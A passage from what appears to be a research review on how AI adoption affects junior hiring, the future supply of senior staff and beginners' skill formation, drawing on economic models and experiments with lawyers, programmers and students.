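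Layoff counts also miss people whom companies never hire. Employment at the Danish adopters fell far below its earlier trend without more people leaving, so Challenger would have recorded nothing unusual there. The counts can therefore exaggerate AI's effect on current workers and still miss most of its effect on job seekers.

In Germany, employers rarely blame AI for not hiring beginners. The ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026) reports that 29% of HR managers are not hiring at entry level. Only 4% of that group gave AI and automation as the reason, or about one in 86 of all the managers. These answers are no better evidence of cause than the American layoff announcements. A manager may know that the budget for trainees is gone but not that the finance department expects AI to do their work.

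Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast want employers that cite AI when cutting jobs to name the work it changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). If an insurer says that software now handles routine claims, for example, outsiders can at least check whether it still advertises for people to process them.

### Three forecasts

Some of the starkest warnings come from people who build AI, including two quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Elon Musk expects that even if AI turns out well, "probably none of us will have a job". In the United States, 10% unemployment would mean about ten million more people out of work than now.

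People who share this view can point to the fall in junior employment in the 41-country study, but that fall was 3%, far less than half, and total employment at the affiliates seems to have risen slightly. These results don't refute the forecast, because the data end in March 2026 and Amodei and Musk are talking about AI that can do much more. Employment at adopters would also grow in the early stages of widespread job loss if they were taking business from other companies, as in the worst case of the two-company example.

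A second group expects AI to change who does what but eliminate few jobs overall. In their book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that AI can automate a task, but most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to do together. Chicago Booth Review gives radiologists as an example. Ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and take responsibility for reports. Radiology is only one profession, though, and today's general-purpose AI can do a much wider range of tasks than scan-reading software.

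Divya Kirti, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), takes a similar view of jobs as a whole. Kirti cites research showing that hiring demand has fallen by about 10% in jobs where AI is more useful, but adds that employers still want people in those jobs (Liu, 2026, *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*). IMF head Kristalina Georgieva has warned that AI could affect around 40% of jobs worldwide. That figure includes jobs that AI improves, though it is sometimes taken as a forecast of job losses. According to a headline on the *Jobs & economy* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI, the World Economic Forum expects 89 million net new jobs by 2032, with AI adding only 400,000.

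The 41-country study supports this position best, because senior employment rose while junior employment fell. But it shows a reshuffle only within companies. For there to be "little net loss" across the economy, the people who missed out on junior jobs would also have to find other work, and the study did not track them. Someone who would have become a junior analyst at an affiliate of a company that adopted AI may now be an analyst elsewhere, a delivery driver or unemployed.

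Other economists think it is too early to tell. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for researchers to detect an effect on graduates. Melanie Arntz, deputy director of the IAB, wants researchers to keep watching AI as a possible influence beyond 2025 because it is developing so quickly. Theirs is the most defensible view of total employment, since even the 41-country study offers only suggestive evidence on it. But the same doubt does not apply to everything in the study, which already shows a shift toward senior staff.

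*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. More people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it, and concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries. US employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues were more optimistic about their own employers, where they expected AI to raise employment by an average of 0.5% over three years. The executives running those companies expected a small cut. The questions and samples differ, but people may well expect AI to destroy jobs in general while thinking that their own company won't lose any.

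## Who becomes senior later if companies hire fewer juniors now?

Today's senior engineers and accountants were once juniors, so if companies hire fewer juniors now, experienced staff may be scarce in ten or fifteen years, even if the total number of jobs doesn't fall. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, warned that leaders who automate junior tasks without replacing the learning "may save time today while weakening their future pipeline". Johnson, in *Can New Graduates Compete With AI?*, calls this a "pipeline paradox". Both write about AI and entry-level work in general, but the 41-country study provides a concrete example of their concern, since the AI adopters in it had more seniors who will eventually need replacing and fewer juniors to succeed them.

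Jason Furman's career helps explain why people find the argument persuasive. He was a junior staffer at the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton and chaired it from 2013 to 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman estimates that AI could now do 95% of the junior job, which was mostly analysis and drafting, but not the chair's job, which is mostly meetings, briefings and testimony. Yet he credits the junior job, and the mentoring he got there, with making him who he is.

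### What the argument assumes

A smaller intake leads to a shortage only if four things are true:

- Senior staff mostly come from junior posts.
- They learn what they need by doing junior work.
- Employers will still want as many senior staff when today's juniors are ready.
- Companies and workers won't adjust in time.

Most senior staff start as juniors. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, point out that lawyers advise clients only after years of reviewing contracts and researching precedents. But people don't all stay where they started. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, used LinkedIn career histories to show that young workers quickly move into better-paid, less routine occupations during their first ten years. A bank that trains too few analysts may therefore find its future managers elsewhere, as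 long as someone else is training them. This makes it safer to assume that a whole economy needs juniors now to have senior staff later than to assume the same of any one employer.

In a survey described in WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*, a majority of workers agreed that routine junior tasks help build the skills for more advanced work. These are opinions, not measurements of learning, and people know only the route they took. Some junior tasks also teach more than others. Looking for unusual clauses in a contract, for example, is better preparation for advising clients than formatting the contract is.

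Future demand for senior staff is the hardest part to judge. Companies that adopt AI have wanted more of them so far, but the shortage that hiring fewer juniors might cause would come in the 2030s, and Wang and colleagues already score senior jobs as more exposed to AI than junior ones. If AI can do much of today's senior work before today's juniors are ready for it, there may be no shortage, but there would also be fewer careers to enter.

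### How large could the shortage be?

The hypothetical company with 300 juniors and 700 seniors can show what happens if nobody adjusts. Suppose 4% of its seniors leave each year. It needs 28 promotions to replace them, so it promotes about 9.3% of its juniors a year. After adopting AI it has 747 seniors and 291 juniors. About 30 seniors now leave each year, but at the old promotion rate only 27 juniors move up. The shortfall is

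1 − (0.97 ÷ 1.067) ≈ 9%.

The shortfall depends only on the two percentage changes from the 41-country study. It would be the same if 6% of seniors left each year, or if half the staff were junior, as long as the company's promotions had previously matched its departures. If junior employment fell by 9%, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found at US adopters, and senior employment grew as much as in the 41-country study, the shortfall would be about 15%.

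The effect of three fewer promotions a year adds up. If the company keeps 291 juniors and promotes 27 of them a year, its senior staff slowly shrinks toward 679, where the 4% who leave each year equal the 27 promoted.

| Years after the change | Senior staff | Below the 747 it wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 747 | 0 |
| 5 | 734 | 13 |
| 10 | 724 | 23 |
| 20 | 709 | 38 |
| Long run | 679 | 68 |

The company would take 29 years to fall back to the 700 seniors it started with. With an effect of the size the 41-country study reports, the pipeline argument therefore implies a slow loss of experienced people at a single adopter. A sudden shortage would require much deeper cuts in junior staff, or cuts at most employers at once.

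The company could also close the gap in several ways, and any one of these changes would be enough.

| Adjustment | Before | Needed to keep 747 seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Faster promotion | 9.3% of juniors a year | 10.3% of juniors a year |
| Later retirement | Seniors stay 25 years on average | Seniors stay 27.5 years |
| More juniors | 291 | 320 |
| AI does senior work | Company needs 747 seniors | Company needs 679 |

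Faster promotion produces less experienced seniors, though it looks like the cheapest option. Juniors also leave their posts sooner, so the company has to recruit about three more beginners a year to stay at 291. The published estimates can't rule out that the company got its 47 extra seniors by promoting juniors early. If it did, it has already used some of its room to speed up promotion.

Later retirement works immediately, while recruiting more juniors is slow because, at a promotion rate of 9.3% a year, a new junior waits about eleven years on average for promotion. The company would also need more juniors than the 300 it had before AI, since a larger senior staff loses more people every year. If AI did 9% of the senior work, that would remove the problem.

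Hiring experienced people from competitors would help this company too, but only by passing the shortage on.

### Why companies may train too few people

A company that foresees the shortage may still decide not to train juniors. Suppose a law firm spends £40,000 more on supervising a trainee than the trainee's work brings in. Once trained, the lawyer makes a £60,000 profit for whichever firm employs them. A firm that is sure to keep the lawyer gains £20,000 overall. If there is a 50% chance that the lawyer leaves, the firm can expect only £30,000 back, which is £10,000 less than it spent. A rival that hires the lawyer gets the full £60,000 without paying for the training.

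If every firm trained lawyers, those who left one firm would join another, and the firms together would gain £20,000 per trainee. But each firm would gain even more by leaving the training to others. Firms do risk losing the people they train. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that young software engineers who sat near experienced coworkers later wrote better code, and that other employers were more likely to poach them.

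In the standard analysis, going back to the economist Gary Becker, trainees can solve the problem by accepting lower pay while they learn. At the law firm, a cut of £10,000 would be just enough. But if £30,000 worth of the trainee's work was routine drafting that AI now does for almost nothing, training the same lawyer costs the firm £70,000 instead of £40,000. The firm then loses money even on a lawyer who is certain to stay, unless the trainee accepts a much larger pay cut.

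Ide explains why trainees can't easily do that. Most have no savings, and a bank won't lend against expertise it can't verify or repossess. Their wages also can't fall below zero. So they exchange labour for training, working long hours on routine tasks beside people they can learn from. Ide gives the example of junior investment bankers who work 100 to 110 hours a week. When AI makes that routine work cheap, beginners have less to offer in exchange for training, just as expertise becomes more valuable.

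Afrouzi and colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if pay could adjust freely. In their model, how fast people learn depends on how many tasks companies across an industry leave to workers. One trainee who accepts less pay doesn't change a company's decision to automate. Even if the company kept its junior tasks, that wouldn't change how fast people learn across the industry, because many workers and companies would have to act together to do so.

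### If people learn by doing tasks

Afrouzi and colleagues build this into a model of a whole career. Everyone starts as a worker, gains skill on the job, and becomes a manager once skilled enough for the move to pay off. AI has a single price but two uses. It can do existing tasks in place of workers, and it can help managers create new ones, such as new products. The rate at which workers learn is

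φ = δ × (f − τ*),

where f is the number of tasks, τ* is the number that AI does, and δ measures how much workers learn from each task. Cheaper AI raises τ*, which leaves workers with less to learn from, but it can also raise f.

A simplified version of the model, without managers, shows how much the learning rate matters. In the long run, the average worker's skill is χ ÷ (χ − φ) times a newcomer's, where χ is the rate at which newcomers replace people leaving the workforce and φ is the rate at which workers' skill grows. If 4% leave each year and skill grows by 2% a year, the average worker is twice as skilled as a newcomer. If AI automates half the tasks and nobody creates new ones, skill grows by only 1% a year, and the average worker is only a third more skilled than a newcomer.

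The economy can end up in either of two self-reinforcing states. When people learn quickly, skilled labour is plentiful and cheap, so companies automate less, which leaves more tasks to learn from. When people learn slowly, a shortage of skilled labour raises its price, so companies automate more and people learn even less. In the April 2026 version, cheaper AI improves the fast-learning state but pushes the slow-learning one toward a "human-capital trap", where AI does all the entry-level work and on-the-job learning stops. Company profits are about the same in both states, so companies have little reason to prefer the one that is better for workers.

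Afrouzi and colleagues therefore recommend taxing the profits from automation and subsidising spending on new tasks at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage new tasks.

In slides from summer 2026 under the same title, Afrouzi and colleagues reach a more qualified conclusion. Human skill grows while AI is only moderately productive, because the new tasks matter more than automation, but it collapses when AI becomes very productive and the effect of automation is larger. That collapse is close to efficient, because AI is then so cheap that even a planner who wanted the best for everyone would stop training people. The market outcome is inefficient when AI prices are in an intermediate range.

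That conclusion depends partly on who owns the AI. The slides measure success by total consumption and give every household a share of company profits, whereas the April version paid profits to a negligibly small group. A collapse in the value of training could be a disaster for people who live on their wages, even if total output rises. We also can't use the model to determine which state real economies are in, because it relies on numerical examples rather than estimates from labour-market data.

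### If people learn from experts

Ide's model, which he revised in June 2026, has a different worry: beginners may all find jobs but learn from worse people. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and a novice who works for an expert acquires exactly that expert's skill. Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks, of which machines can do I. Novices do the rest, so every expert who runs a project hires N − I novices. The output of an expert with skill q is

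q × m^I × h^(N − I),

where m and h are the productivity of machines and novices, and m is larger.

Suppose each expert's project needs five novices. Since there are as many novices as experts, the best fifth of experts train the whole next generation. AI then takes over one novice's tasks, so each expert needs only four. The best fifth now train 80% of the novices, and the other 20% go to the next-best experts, who previously couldn't afford to hire novices. No novice is unemployed. Output rises immediately because machines do some tasks better and more experts are running projects. But a fifth of the new generation have learned from less skilled experts, and they go on to train others.

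Ide's result is that automation can slow long-run growth even though it doesn't reduce entry-level employment. If skill follows a Pareto distribution, a pattern with a few people far above the rest, it grows each generation by a factor of

(N − I)^(1/α),

where a higher α means fewer exceptional experts. With α = 2, going from five novices per expert to four lowers growth from 2.24-fold to twofold per generation. Over 30 years, that is about 2.7% a year compared with 2.3%.

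The effect reverses if AI lets experts do more. If it saves the best experts enough supervision time for each to run one and a half projects, they hire six novices instead of five, and skill spreads faster than before. New tasks for people help in the same way. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than expansion, but that evidence covers employment, and nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors went. Ide cites only anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms.

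If Ide is right, the 3% fall in junior employment may be a poor measure of the damage. Juniors who weren't hired by an AI adopter and found work at a less productive local company would still have junior jobs, but they might learn less. The 41-country study doesn't follow those people. But Ide's model assumes that beginners learn only from the expert they work for and copy that expert's skill exactly, which gives the choice of first employer the most weight possible. He relaxes both assumptions in extensions of the model.

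### If young people choose other careers

Experienced people can also become scarce because beginners avoid the career. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy in which early jobs lead to more productive ones. Automating junior tasks lowers people's earnings early in life and raises them later. Most people value money now more than money later, so the career becomes less attractive even if lifetime pay stays the same.

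Suppose someone values €1 of pay in the second half of a career at 60 cents today. The figures below are invented.

| | First half | Second half | Total pay | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career with a ladder, before AI | 40 | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Career with a ladder, after AI | 30 | 110 | 140 | 96 |
| Career without a ladder | 62 | 62 | 124 | 99 |

The career with a ladder is slightly better before AI and worse afterwards, although it still pays more in total. Fewer people then choose it, and the economy ends up with fewer experienced workers. Asriyan and colleagues show that this can reduce long-run output when automation saves companies only a little money. If it saves a lot, the savings outweigh the lost experience. They also found that during earlier waves of robots and software in the United States, employment fell more in industries where automation affected mainly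 junior tasks, as the model predicts. That test concerns older technology and doesn't measure the later supply of experienced people.

They don't conclude that governments should stop it, because the transition is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. A policy that protected junior jobs for the sake of future generations would hurt people alive now. They disagree here with Ide and with Afrouzi and colleagues, in whose models beginners can't pay for the training they want, or companies ignore their effect on how fast an industry learns. The case for a public subsidy depends on those failures, not just on a fall in the number of experienced workers.

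Gaur's paper, dated 3 November 2026, cites both Ide and Afrouzi and colleagues, and its model is the closest of these models to real careers. In it, young workers choose a first occupation partly for what it will teach them. A job as a financial analyst or programmer may build the skills for a management job that AI is less able to do. Gaur estimated how much each occupation prepares people for others by matching the model to the moves young workers actually make in the LinkedIn histories.

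Her main result is that automating one occupation can lead companies to automate more of the jobs further up the same ladder. If fewer people work as analysts, fewer acquire the skills to manage analysts. Managers then become scarcer and more expensive, which gives companies a reason to automate part of the managers' work too. An exposure score based only on the tasks in a manager's job would leave out this effect.

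Gaur also finds that young people can respond by starting in other occupations. Over time, this makes relative wages less sensitive to which jobs AI can do and spreads the gains from automation more evenly between people with different skills. But the change takes a generation of new entrants, and it doesn't help someone who has already spent five years preparing for an occupation that companies are automating.

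### Starting work when jobs are scarce

Even if the economy adjusts, a bad start can hurt a person's career for years. Ide cites studies by Oyer and by Arellano-Bover of young people who entered a weak job market, or who started work when large companies were hiring less. These conditions changed where they got their first job, with lasting effects on their earnings and skills. As a rough illustration, a graduate who starts on 10% less than expected and catches up steadily over ten years loses about half a year's pay in total.

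These findings apply only partly to AI. A recession affects most employers and then ends, so people who took a poor first job can move to a better one when hiring recovers. If AI permanently reduces junior posts in an occupation, people may never get that chance, and the losses could last longer than after a recession. But AI affects some occupations much more than others, so a graduate who would have become a junior programmer may find a good first job in another field, which is harder in a recession. A 3% fall in junior posts at AI adopters is also mild compared with a hiring freeze across a whole economy.

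Industrial robots offer a closer comparison because that shock also came from technology. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) argue that technology shocks harm workers' long-term prospects as well as their current jobs and wages. They used more than 18 million US résumés collected between 2000 and 2017 to estimate each occupation's "career value", which combines its pay with the pay of the occupations it leads to. Brookings, which published the study, gives the example of a construction foreman, whose job may be worth more than a slightly better-paid one that doesn't lead to better jobs. A similar measure would be useful for studying AI because a displaced trainee who finds equally well-paid work may still lose the promotions that the first job offered. But robots mainly replaced production workers, whose routes to promotion differ from those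 of office staff.

### What employers plan and what they do

The most widely reported survey of employers' plans is *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange. Of the 415 chief executives surveyed between January and March 2026, 43% planned to reduce junior roles over the next one to two years, up from 17% in 2025.

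Fortune described this as a plan to cut junior roles, but the question was about the mix of junior, mid-level and senior staff, which can shift without any cuts. However, 45% of all the chief executives expected to keep headcount flat, and at those companies a smaller junior share would mean fewer juniors.

The jump from 17% to 43% also exaggerates how far opinion moved, because the sample changed. At least 140 of the 165 chief executives in 2025 were North American, compared with 231 of the 415 in 2026. In 2026, 69% of those in Asia-Pacific and 50% of those in Europe planned to shift away from juniors. Those figures and the overall 43% imply that roughly a third of North American chief executives planned to do so, up from no more than a fifth in 2025. Plans did therefore turn against juniors, and Kreacic and colleagues found the same trend in a matched sample of listed companies, but the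 change within North America was smaller than the overall figures suggest.

Oliver Wyman's *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage*, the press release for the survey, highlights the 24% of companies leading in AI that planned to increase junior hiring. In the full report, 24% is the share of companies with the highest returns from AI that were shifting toward juniors, while 50% of those companies were shifting away from them. Only 12% of the companies surveyed had returns that high, so the 24% is about a dozen companies.

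A survey by the consultancy KPMG seems to point the other way, but the two surveys needn't conflict, because KPMG asked about staff at all levels. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 55% of chief executives of large US companies expected AI to increase their hiring in 2026, and only 9% planned to cut staff because of AI investments.

Employers know about the pipeline problem. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, which Afrouzi and colleagues cite in their slides, 53% of business leaders named slower development of junior talent as a concern. Kreacic and colleagues found that succession planning was chief executives' most common workforce priority, at 59%. They describe the future talent pipeline as the "harder question" for companies that don't invest in juniors now. But half of the planning time in their survey went to the next 12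 months, which is too soon for a trainee hired today to fill a senior post.

Some employers say they will keep recruiting beginners, but for different work. HRKatha reports on a survey by the IT services company Cognizant and the education company Pearson in which 85% of employers still considered graduate hiring essential and 96% expected entry-level staff to increasingly supervise AI. Both sponsors sell services that companies redesigning junior jobs might buy. Employers can also call graduate hiring essential without committing to hire a particular number of graduates.

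Cognizant hired 25,000 new graduates in 2025 and planned to hire more than that in 2026, according to the newsletter TinyFish. The 2025 figure doesn't show that Cognizant expanded its junior staff, because a large IT company has to replace the many juniors who leave or are promoted each year.

These surveys deserve less weight than records of what companies did, especially since McKinsey's respondents had expected more AI-related staff cuts than they later reported. The US and Danish records of AI adopters point in the same direction as the Oliver Wyman survey. They don't yet show a shortage of experienced people, but it is too early for one to appear, because someone hired as a junior in 2023 would normally still be a junior today.

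## Do beginners still learn the job when AI does part of it?

A trainee lawyer who drafts a contract learns what can go wrong in one. If AI writes the draft, the client still gets the document, but the trainee may miss the lesson. Beginners who get a junior job at a firm that uses AI could reach a senior post without the judgement it requires. The 41-country study counts jobs and doesn't measure learning, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which people work with AI and are then tested without it.

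*Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* (Cline, 2026) lists drafting, research and calibration among the ways routine legal work builds expertise. For example, a trainee who searches for one precedent reads several others along the way and starts to see how courts reason. If an AI system finds the right precedent immediately, the trainee saves time but doesn't read the others.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates performance from learning. Performance is how well someone does a task today, with whatever help they have. Learning is a lasting change in what they can do alone, which Fan writes as

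ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is a person's unaided ability at the start and K₁ is their unaided ability after a period of using AI. Employers mostly see performance. The two can move in opposite directions, because practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning. Finding your own mistake slows the work down, but it also teaches you to recognise the mistake next time.

### Why beginners may hand over the most

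A 2026 model by Caosun and Aral, which the University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model* explains, shows how a sensible decision today can weaken skills later. A worker's output is

y = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u,

where S is the worker's skill and u is the share of the task they delegate to AI. α is what AI adds whatever the user's skill, β is what it adds in proportion to that skill, and γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful. The share that maximises today's output is

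u = (α − (1 − β) × S) ÷ (2 × γ).

If β is below one, less skilled workers do best by delegating more. Suppose α is 0.6 and both β and γ are 0.5. A novice with a skill of 0.4 should delegate 40% of the task, which raises output by 20%, from 0.40 to 0.48. An expert with a skill of 0.8 should delegate 20%, which raises output by only 2.5%. The novice gets the bigger boost, as in many workplace experiments, but also loses twice as much practice. These numbers are invented, and we can't use the model to estimate how much skill people actually lose.

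### What patent lawyers could do without AI

The most realistic test so far followed practising patent lawyers for three months. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers gave an AI drafting tool to a randomly chosen group of the lawyers. Park (2026) describes the design in detail in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper. The experiment included 133 lawyers from eleven US law firms, 90 with the tool and 43 without.

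All the participants drafted patents for fictional inventions after about 10 days and again after about 90. They then had to correct a draft full of errors without using AI. When checking a draft, patent lawyers look for words such as "must" and "essential", for example, because these can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Two lawyers from an outside firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

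| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished | Difference between AI group and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, day 10 | AI group | 105 | +0.34 standard deviations |
| Harder draft, day 90 | AI group | 98 | +0.38 standard deviations |
| Correcting a flawed draft, day 90 | Nobody | 91 | Seniors +0.45, juniors no average gain |

A gain of 0.34 standard deviations moves a lawyer up about 10 percentile points among colleagues without AI. Juniors (lawyers with under seven years' experience) improved their drafts more than seniors did, but only the seniors also did better on average once the AI was gone. In the Google Research summary *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko add that the juniors had more strong results and more weak ones.

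In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, Autor advises young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence". A junior who hands in a good AI-assisted draft can easily take its quality as a sign of their own ability. The patent results show that the quality of the work and the junior's ability can differ, but they don't show whether the juniors misjudged themselves. PsyPost reports on an experiment that measured this kind of misjudgment. People who used ChatGPT on a 20-question test thought they had answered about 17 correctly, but their average was closer to 13. They still scored about three points higher than an earlier group without AI, so AI had helped them, but less than they thought.

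The finding about juniors rests on very few people. Only 24 juniors completed the unaided task, seven of them in the group without AI. If scores vary about as much in both groups, the margin of error for the difference is roughly

2 × √(1/7 + 1/17) ≈ 0.9 standard deviations.

The experiment could therefore have missed a gain or loss among the juniors as large as the seniors' gain. For the seniors, the same rough calculation gives a margin of about 0.5, slightly more than their measured gain. Adjusting for differences between the lawyers may narrow the range, but neither result is precise.

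The trial was smaller than planned. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, had registered a plan for up to 350 lawyers to correct sample drafts at the start and again three months later. Park lists only the later review, so we can't see how much any individual improved. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that Google paid for the study and supplied the tool, and that the firms regularly draft patents for Google.

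The seniors' gain also has a narrower possible explanation. The researchers had used AI to generate the flawed draft, and lawyers who had spent three months editing AI text may have learned to recognise its typical mistakes, which is useful but isn't the same as better legal judgement.

### What programmers learned about a new tool

Shorter experiments can control more closely what people learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works and how to read and debug code that uses it.

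In *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026), the AI users scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The 17% gap that Shen and Tamkin report is in percentage points, so the AI users' average was about a quarter lower than the others'. The AI users weren't significantly faster either, and some spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups.

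| How they used AI | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug the code repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had AI write the code, and scored 26 points higher. The best scores came from people who let AI write the code and then studied it, so generating code doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. However, the 26 people fell into six groups of only about four each, and they chose how to use the assistant, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

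Working through errors seems to explain part of the difference. The Decoder notes that programmers without AI ran into many more errors specific to Trio, and Shen and Tamkin think resolving them taught those programmers how the library works. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions.

The participants weren't beginners at programming. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) calls them mostly junior engineers. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, which Shen and Tamkin had told them to finish as fast as they could. That instruction encourages people to delegate, much as a deadline does at work. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the paper proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The paper doesn't prove that, but it does show that someone can finish a task with AI and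 understand much less of it than a colleague who took about as long.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar difference between ways of practising in a much larger group. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more reliant on AI generally improved more slowly. That wasn't true of users who had competed in ICPC or IOI, two elite contests that don't allow AI. Those contests may select people who use AI in addition to practising. The study is observational, so loss of interest may have led some users both to rely more on AI and to improve more slowly.

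### Other tests without AI

Experiments on school and university students can show how much people retain, although students are not employees. Fan reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to an ordinary AI chatbot raised practice-problem scores by 48%, but students who had access later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had never had it.

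The loss can last for weeks. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 adults, also in Fan's review, and AI users did about 0.4 standard deviations worse once they had to work alone. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

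*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles to study how much people still thought for themselves. When asking AI cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Their later skill was more closely linked to how much they kept reasoning independently than to how often they asked. But weak puzzle-solvers may ask more and reason less, so differences in ability could explain part of the link.

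### When AI helps people learn

AI can also explain a concept in several ways and give feedback when no senior colleague is available. In several experiments, people who practised with AI did better on their own afterwards.

Fan also reviews a supervised trial of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes. Students with access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their advantage when they had to work on their own. AI users also spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the work more.

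Beginners can also learn from examples that AI writes. Lira (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI put in less effort than people who practised alone, but did better on an unaided test a day later. In a follow-up, people who only read an AI-written cover letter improved as much as those who could work with the tool. This is evidence against the idea that people learn only by struggling. Juniors have always learned partly by reading seniors' good work, and AI can produce an example for the exact case a beginner is working on.

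The largest benefit in Fan's review came when learners did the work and AI assessed it. Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practise empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them, and the adults improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A bank could train new advisers for difficult customer conversations in the same way.

Bastani's trial included a second version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Practice scores rose by 127% among students who used it, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students without AI. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that immediate learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher with a purpose-built learning system than with an ordinary AI assistant. This comparison of two AI systems shows that design matters, but not that either system is better than learning without AI.

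Leaving beginners to work everything out can also go wrong. Alsaiari and colleagues ran a semester-long trial with 329 students and found that direct AI feedback made students far more likely to revise their work than prompts that only asked them to reflect. A mixture of the two worked best. Many novices didn't know what to do with the reflective prompts. Trainees would probably have the same trouble with a senior who answers their every question with another question.

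There is less evidence that AI lets beginners learn from harder work sooner. It clearly lets them produce such work, as the patent juniors' drafts show. But Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped non-technical consultants with data science, and they lost the extra ability once they no longer had the AI. A junior may need to do the harder work many times, with someone explaining the mistakes, before learning anything that lasts.

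### Which skills may no longer need learning

A lower unaided score matters only if people need the skill tested. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a programmer can quickly fix a syntax error by asking AI. They expect remembering syntax to matter less than designing systems, so a junior who never memorises Trio's commands may lose nothing of value.

The case for learning to check work is stronger. Nordqvist notes that under US patent office guidance, lawyers who use AI are still responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, so a lawyer who delegates the drafting still has to notice when a claim is wrong. If AI becomes better than most people at checking, that skill will also lose some of its value, but someone will still have to decide what the client needs and whether to trust the result.

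Dropping one skill is risky when others may depend on it. The seniors in the patent trial, who had learned to draft largely without generative AI, did better at reviewing. Perhaps people learn to review by drafting. But the seniors also had years of feedback and experience with clients, and the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

### Twenty-six young professionals in Montréal

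None of these trials shows how beginners decide when to use AI on an ordinary working day. Researchers at the Université de Montréal asked 26 professionals aged 22 to 35 to log their AI use for a week, then interviewed each one. *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?* (LaSalle, 2026) reports that most had less than five years' experience and used AI for only a limited part of their work.

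Some beginners used AI as a tutor. One who had little experience with infrastructure learned enough to work on an infrastructure project. Another asked AI questions to avoid pestering coworkers. That helps a shy beginner, but it could also mean fewer conversations with colleagues who know the company and might notice what the beginner has misunderstood.

Many beginners knew that relying on AI could keep them from learning the job, and they sometimes did a task themselves because they wanted to learn it. Whether they had time to do this depended partly on their employer. The time AI saved often went into other tasks or came with higher expectations, which leaves less time for slow practice. People used AI more where employers offered suitable tools, training and clear rules. Some didn't know whether their employer had an AI policy.

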